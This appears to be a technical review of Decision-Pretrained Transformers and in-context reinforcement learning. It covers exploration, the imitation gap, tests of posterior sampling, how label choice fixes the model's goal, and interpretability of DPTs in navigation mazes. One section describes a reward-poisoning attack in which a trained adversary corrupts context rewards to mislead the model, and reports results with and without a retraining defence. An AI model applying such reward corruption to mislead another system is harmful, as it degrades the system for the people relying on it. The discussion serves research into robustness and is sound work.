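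Yang and Chen write that a transformer trained only on a fixed dataset lacks exploration, while Lee and colleagues describe the DPT's exploration as comparable to that of hand-designed algorithms. Much of this apparent disagreement goes away if we distinguish trying uncertain options from looking for information. Yang and Chen's bonus for hard-to-predict rewards would not necessarily help with the extra arm, because an unpredictable reward isn't always informative. At the start, an ordinary arm's payout is less predictable than the extra arm's, with about five times the variance.

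### Poisoned doors

Researchers in imitation learning ran into the same problem before the DPT existed. They train a student network to copy a teacher, and it is often convenient to use a teacher that has information the student lacks, such as a route planner with the full map. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) shows how badly this can fail.

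In their example, an agent faces $N$ doors. The first opens only with a code, which is the same in every episode, and gives a reward of 1. The other doors have no lock. One of them, chosen at random in each episode, gives a reward of 2, and all the rest give −2. An agent that cannot tell these doors apart should learn the code and open the first door every time. The teacher knows where the reward of 2 is and goes straight there, so the student never sees anyone enter the code. The best it can do as an imitator is to open one of the unlocked doors at random, with an expected return of

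$$\frac{2-2(N-2)}{N-1}=-\frac{2(N-3)}{N-1}.$$

This is about −0.67 with four doors and −1.6 with eleven, while the locked door reliably gives 1. The teacher makes the best possible choice in every episode, yet the student still learns a policy that loses reward on average.

Weihs and colleagues explain this with a result that they call policy averaging. Let $S$ be the full state of the world, which the teacher sees, and $f(S)$ the part that the student sees. If the student can represent any policy based on what it sees, the policy that best imitates the teacher is

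$$\pi_{\text{student}}(o)=\mathbb{E}\big[\pi_{\text{teacher}}(S)\mid f(S)=o\big].$$

For each observation $o$, the student averages the teacher's action probabilities over all the states that look the same to it. For a DPT, the observation is the record and the query, and the teacher is the labeller who knows the task. The formula then assigns each action a probability equal to the chance that it is the best one, as in the derivation from the loss.

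Averaging leads to useful exploration in a bandit because the task stays the same and the agent can correct its mistakes. The same would be true of the doors if the good one stayed in place and the agent could learn from each result. With eleven doors, a posterior sampler would open 4.5 bad doors on average before it found the good one. Over $T$ rounds it would earn about $2T-18$, which beats the locked door's $T$ only if there are more than 18 rounds. The sampler would behave the same way with fewer rounds, because its probabilities don't depend on the size of the losses or the time left to recover them.

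In another of Weihs and colleagues' examples, the goal is at one end of a corridor and the student can see only a short distance. The teacher can see the goal and walks straight to it, going left half the time and right half the time, so in the middle of the corridor the student takes each step in a random direction. If it starts ten squares from each end and can see one square ahead, it needs 81 steps on average to get within sight of an end, compared with nine if it walked steadily in either direction. The version of the DPT in Lee and colleagues' theorem would avoid this, because after one step to the right it would treat the goal as being on the right for the rest of the episode. It could not solve the poisoned doors example in the same way, because the labels never include the safe door.

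*A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent choosing between two doors. Opening one gives a reward of 10 for finding gold, and opening the other gives −100 for meeting a tiger. The agent can first listen for the tiger, for a reward of −1. The expert knows where the gold is and never listens, so an imitator opens a door at random and gets an average return of −45, ignoring the discounting of later rewards. If listening always reveals the tiger's door, an agent that listens first gets 9.

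They also describe how this could happen to a fruit-picking robot that learns by copying people. A person can tell by touch whether a fruit is ripe. A robot with only a camera would do better to turn the fruit and look at the other side, but the people it copies have no reason to do that.

If an action is useful only to someone who lacks information, a fully informed labeller will not choose it, so a model that predicts the labels well will almost never take it. This prediction follows from the labels, but none of these tasks is a test of a trained DPT.

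### When the model predicts an average

The exploration described so far depends on the model outputting a probability for each action. When the action is a number, such as a price, the model is often trained to output a single number, with a penalty for the squared distance from the label. Wang and colleagues show that the ideal prediction is then the average of the best actions for each task, weighted by how probable the task is. This leaves no distribution to sample from, so the exploration can disappear.

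In one of their examples, a shop sets a price $a$ without knowing which of two equally likely demand curves it faces. Average sales are either $2-a$ or $(4-a)/5$, plus noise. The best price is 1 in the first case and 2 in the second, so the ideal model starts with their average, 1.5. At that price, average sales are 0.5 under both curves, so the results give no evidence about which curve is right. The probabilities stay at 50% each, and the model keeps the price at 1.5 forever. Compared with the best price, the shop loses an average of 0.25 per round in the first case and 0.05 in the second, so regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. If the labels 1 and 2 were separate options and a program sampled between them, the first few sales would begin to reveal which curve is right.

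The example relies on the coincidence that the two curves cross at exactly the average price. Wang and colleagues saw no such permanent failure in their experiments, even with unmodified models. They attribute this to a trained network's small errors, which shift its actions slightly away from the ideal ones. In this example, any price other than 1.5 would provide some information. They prove a regret bound in which the errors reduce the reward slightly in every round but also help to distinguish the possible tasks.

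In a simulation of linear bandits with four possible tasks, the exact averaging rule, which is the ideal predictor, approached the best action more slowly than the trained transformer did. If the proposed explanation is right, the averaging rule explored too little, and the transformer did better partly because it predicted less accurately. The transformer's extra exploration was not purposeful. The flow-matching output used in *Vintix II* avoids underexploring more reliably, because it samples from the possible labels instead of averaging them.

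### Do trained models match the theory?

Lee and colleagues' theorem describes a model that fits its training distribution perfectly. Chen and colleagues tested whether real models behave like posterior samplers by checking two conditions that any posterior sampler must meet.

The first, sufficient-statistic invariance, concerns details of the record that shouldn't affect predictions. In a bandit with bell-curve noise of known size, the number of pulls and the total reward contain all the evidence about an arm, so two records with the same counts and totals should lead to the same predictions. Chen and colleagues altered records without changing these numbers, either by sorting the pulls from lowest to highest reward or by replacing each arm's rewards with their average plus random noise that added up to zero. They then measured how much the model's probabilities changed, on 5,000 records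 for each setting.

The DPT failed all 56 of these tests, which covered three types of bandit, both deployment modes and records of various lengths. The p-values ranged from about 0.0002 to less than $10^{-300}$. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the average change were zero.

The second condition, the martingale property, is that a posterior sampler's probabilities should not change on average as it simulates future data. If it gives an arm 30% now and simulates many possible futures from its own predictions, its later probabilities for that arm should average 30%. The test requires a model to generate rewards as well as actions, which a plain DPT cannot do, so Chen and colleagues tested two variants that also predict rewards. DPT′ predicts the best arm and the reward it would give, while GDPT predicts the next action and reward in records produced by Thompson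 sampling. DPT′ failed every martingale test. GDPT failed 78 of 80, even though its regret in the basic bandit was close to that of Thompson sampling.

Such tiny p-values are easy to misread as large errors. The test statistic is

$$T^2=N\,\bar z^{\top}S^{-1}\bar z,$$

where $N$ is the number of records, $\bar z$ is the average change in the probabilities and $S$ describes how much the changes vary from record to record. For a given average change, $T^2$ grows in proportion to $N$, so with 5,000 records even a slight but consistent change gives a very small p-value. Dividing $T^2$ by $N$ and taking the square root removes this effect and gives the average change in standard deviations. Chen and colleagues do not report this figure, but it can be worked out from their p-values:

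| Test | p-value | Average change, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that would fail the test with five arms | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| DPT, linear bandit, online, 25 pulls, rewards replaced | 0.0002 | 0.08 |
| DPT, basic bandit, offline, 50 pulls, sorted | $3\times10^{-112}$ | 0.32 |
| DPT, basic bandit, online, 50 pulls, rewards replaced | below $10^{-300}$ | above 0.53 |

By the usual conventions of statistics, these effects range from negligible to medium-sized. They are measured in standard deviations, and the p-values don't show how large a standard deviation is. If the changes have a standard deviation of one percentage point across records, an effect of 0.32 is about a third of a point, which would hardly affect any decision, but if the standard deviation is 20 points, the same effect is more than six points. The test also measures only the average change, so large changes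 in opposite directions could cancel out. The results are very strong evidence that the models are not exact posterior samplers, but they don't show how far off the models are or how much reward they lose as a result.

The altered records are also unusual. In a sorted record, the rewards rise steadily, which would almost never happen in training. The replacement noise has a standard deviation of nearly 0.6, about twice the 0.3 in the training data for the basic bandit. These differences would not affect an exact posterior sampler, so the tests of the theoretical claim are fair. But a network could fail them and still be accurate on the records it normally receives.

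The architectures also differed, because Chen and colleagues gave their models information about the position of each pull in the record, which Lee and colleagues had deliberately left out. This may explain some of the sensitivity to sorting, but it cannot be the whole explanation. Chen and colleagues also built versions whose output does not depend on the order of the pulls, and those still failed when the rewards were replaced.

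The martingale failures of DPT′ are weaker evidence than they look. DPT′ learns to predict the reward of the best arm, but when it generates an imaginary future, it picks an arm that may not be the best and gives it a reward as if it were. The rewards it generates are therefore too high, so even a perfectly trained DPT′ would probably fail. GDPT does not have this flaw, so its failures are stronger evidence, though some are slight. In bandits with rewards of 0 or 1, several of its p-values were between 0.01 and 0.05, which corresponds to a change of about 0.05 standard deviations. Each martingale test also started from a single record, so it does not show how common the problem is.

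Posterior sampling therefore only approximately describes what trained DPTs do. Their departures from it could in principle include some information-seeking, but these tests were not designed to detect that, and the log-loss gives no reason to expect it. In a simulated 20-armed bandit with four possible tasks, Wang and colleagues found that their transformer chose better arms than exact posterior sampling in the first few rounds, which they attribute to greedier behaviour.

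### Labels that would teach it to look for information

A defender of the DPT could reply that the labels are at fault rather than prediction. The labeller could instead supply the best action for someone who knows only the record. In the problem with the revealing arm, the label for an empty record would then be the revealing arm, and a model trained to predict it would pull that arm first. In the example with arms A and B, the label at the start would be B if at least two rounds remained and A if only one did.

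This reply is correct. By the policy-averaging result, the best imitation of the teacher is the teacher's own policy when the teacher sees only what the student sees, because no hidden information is left to average over. A prediction objective can therefore produce a model that seeks information, as long as the model is trained to predict actions that gather it.

Such labels take a lot of computation, though. In the original bandit experiments, each record needs only one label, which is easy to look up. The new labels would have to be computed separately for each stage, because the best action changes with the evidence and the number of rounds left. Finding the exact policy means considering every possible result of every possible action up to the last round. Russo and Van Roy note that computing this policy, or even storing it, is generally infeasible. For five arms with rewards of 0 or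 1, there are about $3\times10^{20}$ different tallies of successes and failures within 500 pulls, and a straightforward calculation would have to go through all of them.

Approximations such as information-directed sampling, which looks only one round ahead, take less computation. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) reports that information-directed sampling often outperforms Thompson sampling, sometimes dramatically, and its choices could serve as labels. Learning from human demonstrations alone is harder. Vuorio and colleagues first have to infer what the experts were trying to achieve. They then add an assumption about the penalty for exploring, since the demonstrations contain no exploration, and use a simulator to find the best policy under uncertainty.

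The new labels would also change what the experiment shows. The DPT is interesting because it explores even though none of its labels demonstrates exploration. If the labels came from a policy that seeks information, the model would be more capable, but it would be copying an explorer, much as a model trained with Algorithm Distillation copies a learning algorithm.

The other option is to train the model on the consequences of its actions. Weihs and colleagues have the student imitate the teacher where it can reproduce the teacher's choices and learn from reward everywhere else. On a range of tasks that included the poisoned doors, this worked better than either imitation or reinforcement learning alone. *In-Context Learning for Pure Exploration* (2025) uses two networks. One, like a DPT, learns by supervised prediction to infer the right answer from the data collected so far. The other decides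 what data to collect and learns by reinforcement, with a reward that depends on how well the first network can then infer the answer.

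## Where does its goal come from?

A DPT in a new bandit ends up pulling the best arm, so its goal seems to be high reward. A sceptic could reply that the optimising was done before training began. For every training task, the labeller found the arm with the highest average reward and supplied it as the answer, and the network only learned to predict those answers. When nobody can look up the best action, Lee and colleagues suggest finding it by running a reinforcement-learning algorithm on each training task, even an inefficient one, so reward maximisation still comes before prediction.

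### Labelling the worst arm

If the experimenters kept the loss, architecture and contexts of the basic bandit experiment but labeled each record with the worst arm, the one with the lowest average reward, the ideal model would give each arm the probability that it is the worst. Online, it would try several arms and settle on the one with the lowest average reward.

In this bandit, the reversed model is an exact mirror image of the original. The average rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, the noise is symmetric, and the pulls in the contexts don't depend on the rewards. Replacing every reward $r$ with $1-r$ therefore produces an equally likely record from an equally likely task, except that the best arm has become the worst. For the ideal models,

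$$q_{\text{worst}}(a\mid a_1,r_1,\dots,a_t,r_t)=q_{\text{best}}(a\mid a_1,1-r_1,\dots,a_t,1-r_t).$$

The best of five such arms gives an average reward of 0.83, and the worst gives 0.17. In *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2025) measured a regret of 11.5 over 500 pulls for a DPT trained in this setting, which corresponds to a total reward of about 405. An equally skilled reversed model would collect about 95. Nobody seems to have trained one, but nothing in the loss favours one model over the other.

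The rule for choosing labels, not the loss, therefore determines which goal the model acts on. The experimenters could also label the second-best arm, or the arm whose average reward is closest to 0.5. The rewards in the context are evidence about the label, so a high reward makes an arm more probable under the original labels and less probable under the reversed ones.

A DPT can learn to choose high-reward actions without receiving rewards as input. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* describes a variant whose contexts contain preferences instead of rewards. This variant still trains on action labels, and it generalises well to new tasks.

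### What the labels leave out

The relabelling argument explains why the DPT seeks high reward and not low reward, but the model still has to solve a harder problem than the labeller does. The labeller is given the true averages, so it only has to compare five numbers. The model has to infer which arm is probably best from a few noisy rewards, in new tasks where it isn't given the answer.

The exploring policy also appears nowhere in the training data. A policy that followed the labels would pull the best arm from the first round, and the random procedure that generated the contexts never settles on an arm. The DPT's exploration comes from its uncertainty about the label combined with sampling. In the linear bandits, it explored more efficiently than the algorithm that had collected the contexts.

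So the sceptic is right about the model's goal but wrong about its skill at handling uncertainty. The reversed model would handle uncertainty exactly as well as the original, so this skill cannot be what makes the original seek high reward.

### Which labels produce which algorithm

Lin, Bai and Mei prove a general result about what a model learns from a given kind of label. They call the source of the labels the expert. Let $E_t$ be the expert's probabilities for its action in round $t$, which may depend on the task $M$ and on the full record $D_T$, including later rounds. With enough data and a large enough network, the trained model imitates

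$$\bar E_t(a\mid D_{t-1},s_t)=\mathbb{E}\big[E_t(a\mid D_T,M)\;\big|\;D_{t-1},s_t\big],$$

which is the expert's behaviour averaged over everything the model cannot see. This is policy averaging again, now extended to experts that know how the record continues. The three kinds of label that they consider lead to different algorithms:

| Training method | What the expert sees | What the ideal model does |
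|---|---|---|
| Algorithm distillation | The record so far | Copies the expert's learning algorithm |
| DPT | The task | Thompson sampling |
| Approximate DPT | The whole record, but not the task | Thompson sampling, if the labels are random draws from the right probabilities |

The condition in the last row is easy to violate. In the earlier example, arm A is the better arm in 60% of tasks and arm B in 40%. If a record contains no pulls of B, an expert who always names the arm most likely to be better will label it A. If no record contains a pull of B, every label is A and the model never pulls B. For the model to learn Thompson sampling, the expert would have to label 40% of these records B.

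Labels also determine how a model explores. Lin, Bai and Mei trained a transformer in simulation on the choices of LinUCB, and its regret was close to LinUCB's. They trained another on optimal actions in five-armed bandits with rewards of 0 or 1, and its regret matched that of Thompson sampling. The upper-confidence-bound rule did better than both in those bandits, so a transformer trained to imitate it might have explored better.

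They also bound the error when data is limited. If $G$ is the expected total reward over $T$ rounds and every reward is between −1 and 1, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\big|G_{\text{model}}-G_{\bar E}\big|\;\le\; c\,T^2\sqrt{\rho}\left(\sqrt{\frac{\log(\mathcal N T/\delta)}{n}}+\sqrt{\varepsilon}\right).$$

Here $c$ is a constant, $n$ is the number of training records, $\mathcal N$ measures how many different algorithms the network can represent, and $\varepsilon$ measures how far the best of them is from the target. The distribution ratio $\rho$ measures how much the records the averaged expert would generate differ from the training contexts. It equals 1 in algorithm distillation, where the two are the same.

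$\rho$ can be enormous for a DPT. If the contexts pick among five arms at random and the averaged expert puts nearly all its probability on one arm, each round multiplies the ratio by almost five. After 20 such rounds, $\sqrt\rho$ is about 10 million, and the bound is too loose to be useful. DPTs trained on random pulls do well anyway, so the bound is far too pessimistic for them. In the simulation with optimal labels, half of the contexts came from Thompson sampling, which keeps $\rho$ at 2 or below. Lee and colleagues' result that all compliant contexts lead to the same ideal model still holds, but how much data it takes to get close to that model may depend heavily on the contexts.

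### How good must the labels be?

Lee and colleagues tested imperfect labels in Dark Room. They trained a separate PPO agent on each of the 80 training goals for 1,000 episodes, or 100,000 steps. The trained agents supplied the labels, and the contexts came from the 80,000 episodes the agents had generated while learning. The resulting DPT performed about as well as the original. With PPO labels and random-walk contexts, performance was slightly worse in some settings.

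These labels were probably close to optimal, since 100,000 steps is a lot of practice on a grid of 100 squares, so the test doesn't show whether worse labels would also work. The test does support the sceptic's point about the goal, because each labelling agent had learned to maximise reward.

Sasnauskas and colleagues replaced a random 30% of the labels in a bandit experiment with the second-best arm. Lin, Bai and Mei's result implies that an ideal model trained on such labels would give the second-best arm a probability of 30% even when the data made clear which arm was best. With five arms, the second-best yields about 0.17 less reward per pull than the best on average, so sampling from these probabilities would add about 25 to regret over 500 pulls. In the experiment, regret rose from 13.0 to 25.9, about half the predicted increase. The increase may have been smaller because the model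 had already gone through ordinary DPT training.

These errors don't go away as the context grows, because the model is correctly predicting a labeller who makes mistakes. If the program took the most likely arm, the errors would stop affecting its choices once the model had identified the best arm, since 70% of the labels are still correct. But the program would lose the exploration that sampling provides.

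### Training without optimal labels

Companies and laboratories have far more records of mediocre behaviour than optimal labels. A model that simply predicts the recorded actions will imitate the mediocrity. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning From Suboptimal Historical Data* presents a method called the Decision Importance Transformer (DIT), which uses the recorded actions as labels but gives some of them more weight than others. For $m$ records of $H$ steps each, its policy network $T_\theta$ minimises

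$$-\frac{1}{mH}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\exp\!\left(\frac{\hat A_h^i}{\eta}\right)\log T_\theta\!\left(a_h^i\mid s_h^i,D^i\right).$$

The exponential factor brings reward back into the loss, which would otherwise be ordinary imitation. For each step, the researchers add up the rewards that followed it in the record, discounting later ones. They train one transformer to predict this total from the state and the earlier record, and another to predict it from the action as well. The difference between the two predictions, the advantage $\hat A$, estimates how much better the recorded action was than the recorded policy's average in that state. The constant $\eta$ controls how strongly the advantage affects the weights.

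Suppose the recorded policy takes a good action, worth 1, 20% of the time and a bad action, worth 0, the other 80%. Its average reward is 0.2, so the advantages are 0.8 and −0.2. With $\eta=1$, the value used in the experiments, the weights are about 2.2 and 0.8, and the ideal model takes the good action 40% of the time. With $\eta=0.1$, it would almost always take the good action. If someone reversed the sign of every reward, the same loss with $\eta=1$ would reduce the good action's frequency to 8%.

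Whether this is still pure prediction depends on what counts as a target. The targets are recorded actions, their weights are fixed before the policy network starts training, and the network gets no credit for the effects of its outputs. The experimenters could get the same ideal model by copying each recorded action into the dataset in proportion to its weight and using the ordinary loss. In that sense, DIT is still trained by prediction. But the paper also shows that, in an idealised version, minimising the weighted loss amounts to finding the policy $\pi$ that maximises

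$$\mathbb{E}\big[A(s,a)-\eta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_b)\big],$$

the expected advantage minus a penalty for departing from the recorded policy $\pi_b$. The loss has the form of a prediction objective, but it is built to improve reward. In the DPT, reward decides which action becomes the label. In DIT, it decides how much each label counts.

DIT works well when the data contains enough good actions. In Dark Room, the training records earned less than 30% of the optimal reward on average. Online, DIT started below the DPT and Algorithm Distillation but soon overtook both, while the unweighted version did poorly. The comparison may be unfair to the DPT, though. The records mixed random moves with moves from an optimal policy, so the moves gave clues to the goal. The DPT may have learned to rely on those clues, which are missing when it starts from an empty context. The optimal moves also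 gave DIT good actions to favour. The researchers consider it highly unlikely that near-optimal actions could be inferred from random records alone. *Random Policy Enables In-Context Reinforcement Learning within Trust Horizons* (2024) states that DIT needs more than 30% of the context data to come from well-trained policies.

Reward can also be absent from the loss. *Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning from Noise Distillation* (2023) adds noise to mediocre policies to create artificial learning histories, then trains a transformer to predict the next action. The trained model can outperform the best policy in its data. The designers set the direction of improvement by choosing the policies and arranging the noise so that the histories look like a learner's progress.

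Lin, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Data to Strong Policy*, move beyond prediction. Their transformer estimates the total future reward $\hat Q(x_t,a)$ of each action, where $x_t$ is the record so far together with the current state. The loss for each step is

$$\Big(\hat Q(x_t,a_t)-\big[r_t+\max_{a'}\hat Q(x_{t+1},a')\big]\Big)^2.$$

The target in square brackets contains the reward and the model's own estimate of the best return that could follow. Nobody supplies this target in advance. The loss now includes the search for the best action, which the DPT's labeller does before training. This is Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning method, applied to recorded data. The network still never acts during training, but its objective is no longer prediction.

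Because $x_{t+1}$ includes the latest result, an ideal version of this model would also choose actions for the information they provide. In the example with arms A and B, it would try B when two rounds remain and choose A in the last round, whereas the ideal DPT's choice does not depend on how many rounds are left.

Lin, Xiong and colleagues report strong gains on random data over a transformer that predicts the recorded actions. This comparison doesn't show that Q-learning beats a DPT, because a DPT's labels are much better than random actions. *Scalable In-Context Q-Learning* (2025) likewise reports that performance on data of mixed quality drops when the Q-learning part of its method is removed, leaving purely supervised training.

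### Changing the rewards in the context

If a DPT treats reward as evidence about the label, then false rewards should mislead it in predictable ways. The simplest test would be to replace every reward $r$ in a trained DPT's context with $1-r$. In the basic bandit, an ideal DPT would then pull the worst arm as reliably as it normally pulls the best. Shuffling the rewards among the pulls would instead leave the model with little evidence about which arm is best. Neither test appears to have been published for a DPT.

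Shuffling would be especially informative for a DPT trained on contexts with extra pulls of the best arm. If the model kept choosing the most frequently pulled arm after the shuffle, it would be following the recorded choices more than the rewards.

The closest existing experiment is by Sasnauskas and colleagues, who trained an attacker to mislead the DPT by changing the rewards it receives. In the bandits, the attacker learned a fixed amount to add to or subtract from each arm's reward, which it could apply on a random 40% of the pulls. The researchers measured how well the DPT did according to the true rewards. They also retrained the DPT on contexts with corrupted rewards, still using the truly best action as the label.

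| Task | DPT, true rewards | DPT, corrupted rewards | Retrained DPT, corrupted rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-armed bandit (regret) | 11.5 | 59.4 | 24.8 |
| Linear bandit (regret) | 3.4 | 71.4 | 2.5 |
| Dark Room with two goals (reward) | 306.8 | 143.5 | 267.5 |

The corrupted rewards badly misled the original DPT, so it clearly uses the rewards in its context. In the five-armed bandit, it still did much better than random pulling, which would give a regret of about 167. This makes sense because 60% of the rewards were genuine.

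The retrained model shows more directly that reward works as evidence. Suppose an arm truly averages 0.9 and the attacker subtracts 2 on 40% of its pulls. The recorded average falls to 0.1, so a model that simply chose arms with high recorded rewards would avoid the arm. But the rewards cluster around 0.9 and −1.1, and a model that has learned how the attacker behaves can discount the lower cluster. After retraining, the DPT corrected for much of the corruption. Retraining kept the same loss and the same rule for choosing labels, and changed only the relation between the recorded rewards and the labels.

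Results for general language models are mixed. In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) gave language models their own earlier answers with a numerical score for each. The answers improved as the context grew, and the researchers concluded that the models were optimising the scores. To check whether the scores mattered, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, flipped, randomised or removed them in two sets of programming problems and a text-based science game. The models still improved nearly as much as with true scores, and even with flipped scores they did much better than a model with no earlier attempts in its context.

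The models tended to repeat the attempts in their context. On the programming problems, 34% of one model's programs matched one of ten stored attempts when those attempts were in its context, compared with 16% when they weren't. True scores made it repeat the best attempt more often and the worst less often, but only by about one percentage point or less. Moving the best attempt to the end of the context had a much larger effect, raising its share from 3% to 13%.

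Kwon and colleagues also tested six models on the same stored attempts with true, flipped and random scores. True scores led to better results than both of the others in only 14 of 360 combinations of model and problem. As evidence that models ignore the scores, this figure is weaker than it looks and less convincing than the measurements of repetition. In 213 combinations, the stored attempts didn't help at all, and the researchers counted ties as showing no sensitivity to the scores. If there were no ties among the other 147, true scores should have come out ahead about a third of the time by chance alone, so ties were probably common.

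*LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners* (2024) reports nearly the opposite. Its models improved greatly when they received rewards for their own predictions, but hardly at all when the researchers removed or inverted the rewards. The tasks may explain some of the difference. Kwon and colleagues suggest that learning from stored attempts works mainly when the model can already produce good answers, and then almost any relevant attempt might help.

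Kwon and colleagues also note that models trained specifically for in-context reinforcement learning may behave differently. A DPT trained on random pulls has to use the rewards in its contexts to predict well, because they are the only evidence about which arm is the label. A language model's training text contains many other clues to what comes next, so the model can often predict well without learning to use rewards this way.

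## What happens inside the model?

A DPT's choices depend on the rewards in its context, but different computations could produce that dependence. In a maze, the network might plan a route, or estimate how valuable each location is and move to a better one. It might also rely on a trick that works only in the kind of maze it trained on. An observer who saw only the moves could not tell which computation the network used.

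### What would count as a learned optimiser

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. Training is an optimiser in this sense, because it searches for weights that lower the loss. If the trained network is also an optimiser, it is called a learned optimiser, or mesa-optimiser.

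Whether a system fits the definition depends on its internal workings, not on what it achieves. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but only the cap's designer searched for a way to do that. Hubinger and colleagues also distinguish the objective a system uses internally from its behavioural objective, which is the one an observer would infer from its actions. An observer would infer that a DPT pursues reward and that a model trained on worst-arm labels avoids it, but neither inference shows that the network contains an objective.

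To show that a DPT is a learned optimiser, researchers would have to find several candidate actions or routes represented in the network, with a score for each. They would also need evidence that the choice depends on the scores, for example that changing a score changes the action. The definition is imprecise, since a bandit model that estimates five averages and picks the highest arguably meets it, although comparing five numbers is a very simple search.

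### A DPT in mazes

Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, looked inside DPTs trained on two kinds of navigation task modelled on rodent experiments. One is a five-by-five grid with a hidden reward square. The other is a tree-shaped maze with seven levels and up to 127 locations, where the reward is at one of the dead ends. From each location in the maze, the model can go up towards the root, down to the left, down to the right, or stay put.

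In Dark Room, the model observed its position directly. In Fang and Rajan's tasks, each location had a code of ten random numbers, and every task had new codes, so the model had to work out from the record which code belonged where. Nearby locations had similar codes, which made this easier. The contexts were random walks with a few adjustments to make them more like an animal's exploration. The test grids had rewards on squares that had never held one in training, and the test maze was a complete tree, which Fang and Rajan had left out of the training set.

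The network had only three layers. In the grid, it started at least six steps from the reward and had 15 steps to collect as much reward as possible. Once its context contained a single reward, its average return was close to the maximum, although performance in some grids was unstable as the context grew.

Fang and Rajan also gave the model walks that reached the reward by a roundabout route. In over 60% of test runs, compared with 2% for random moves, the model took a shortest path instead, even through squares the walk had never visited. These runs covered only two combinations of start, reward and recorded route, each with 100 sets of codes. The shortcuts are less surprising because every training grid had the same size, shape and moves, so the model could store that layout in its weights and use the context only to match the codes to squares.

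For comparison, Fang and Rajan gave the same records to two Q-learning agents, one with a table of values and one with a neural network. Both trained on the record until their estimates settled, and both did worse than the DPT overall. The gap mostly shows the benefit of the DPT's earlier training, since the Q-learning agents started each task untrained. The agent with the table also had an easier task because it didn't have to interpret the codes.

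The tree mazes show that the DPT had learned in pretraining that moves can be reversed. The tabular Q-learning agent did about as well as the DPT from locations that the walk had visited before finding the reward, but worse from locations visited only after the last reward. The walk had recorded the way from the reward to those locations but not the way back, and Q-learning passes value backwards only along recorded moves.

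### How the map forms

A transformer processes its input as a series of tokens. In this study, each recorded move is a token containing the old location, the action, the new location and the reward, and the query is the last token. An operation called attention adds information from earlier tokens to each token's internal representation, a list of 512 numbers, so the representation changes from layer to layer.

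Fang and Rajan gave the model each location in a new grid as the query and compared the resulting representations. When the context held a single move, the representations had no recognisable order. After 250 moves, a two-dimensional plot of them resembled the grid, with neighbouring squares close together. To measure the resemblance, Fang and Rajan assigned squares $d$ moves apart an ideal similarity of $\gamma^d$, where $\gamma$ is a number below 1, and compared these values with the actual similarities between representations. The match improved as the context grew and was best in the second layer. Removing all the rewards from the context hardly changed the match, so the representations reflect the grid's layout more than the route to the reward.

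The maps of the tree mazes were rougher. They separated the main branches but did not locate each place precisely, and removing the rewards affected them more.

The maps also became comparable between environments. With a short context, the model represented all squares similarly. As the context grew, its representations of the same square in two grids with unrelated codes became more alike than those of different squares. The training loss scores only the predicted action, so it doesn't directly reward building a map. The network presumably learned to build one because knowing positions helps it predict the best move.

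### Tests for values and planning

If the model relied on value estimates, the query's representation should contain the value of the current location. Fang and Rajan looked for it with linear decoders, which estimate a quantity from a weighted sum of the numbers in a representation. For the grid, they tried two definitions of the value of a square $s$ when the reward is at $g$:

$$V^*(s)=\gamma^{\,d(s,g)},\qquad V_e(s)=\gamma^{\,d_e(s,g)}.$$

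Here $d$ counts moves and $d_e$ is the straight-line distance. With $\gamma=0.8$, a square diagonally next to the reward has a value of 0.64 using $d$ and 0.73 using $d_e$. The decoders recovered both values with small errors, but the straight-line version more accurately. Since the model cannot move diagonally, Fang and Rajan conclude that the decoders were picking up the model's position on the map and not a true value. This is plausible but not conclusive, because on an open grid, moving to any neighbour with a higher straight-line value also leads to the reward by a shortest path.

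The tree mazes provide better evidence against the model using value estimates. Decoded values were reliable only within two or three steps of the reward, but a route can take up to 12 steps, so they could not guide the model most of the way. Even an accurately decoded value may not affect behaviour, a problem that *Represented but Not Used* (2026) examines in language-model agents.

A model that planned a route to the reward when it chose an action would need information about the locations between its current location and the reward. Fang and Rajan first measured how strongly each recorded move influenced the output. Moves near the current location and near the reward had a strong influence, and those in between had little or none. They then blocked the query's attention to every token involving a given location. This barely affected the predictions when the location was in the middle of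 the route.

These results are good evidence that the model does not retrace the whole route each time it chooses an action. But Fang and Rajan blocked attention in one layer at a time, so the query could have gotten the same information in another layer. The model could also have worked out the route earlier, while processing the record, which is roughly what Fang and Rajan think happens in the tree mazes.

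### Results stored in the record

For the grid, Fang and Rajan propose that the model matches the codes to positions, calculates the angle from its square to the reward, and moves in that direction. If the model is in column 1, row 1 and the reward is in column 4, row 3, the angle is about 34 degrees above horizontal, so moving right is a good choice. By the second layer, decoders could recover the model's position to within one square and the angle to the reward with high accuracy. Blocking that layer's attention to moves near the current square or near the reward made the predictions worse, which suggests that the layer compares the two positions.

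The tree mazes call for a different method. Only six of the 127 locations, those on the way down from the root to the reward, require a left or right turn. Almost everywhere else, the best move is up, so a model that always moved up would choose correctly in about 95% of locations and never find the reward. Fang and Rajan propose this procedure:

1. While processing the record, the model works backwards from the reward towards the root and marks the tokens for moves along that path.
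2. At the query, it looks for marked tokens that include the current location.
3. If there is one, it reads the correct turn from that token. Otherwise, it moves up.

To test this, they restricted what the query could attend to in the last layer. The output stayed the same when the query could attend only to tokens on the path that included the current location, whichever way the recorded move had gone. The output got worse when the query could attend only to tokens off the path. A decoder could also identify which tokens were on the path. It could do so in earlier layers for tokens near the reward than for those at intermediate distances, as we would expect if the marks spread outwards from the reward.

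Reversing moves probably matters here too. Each token can draw only on earlier ones, so a move recorded before the first reward cannot carry a mark. But a walk can leave a dead end only by going back up, and those later moves can carry marks. The model can then reverse a recorded move up to get the correct move down.

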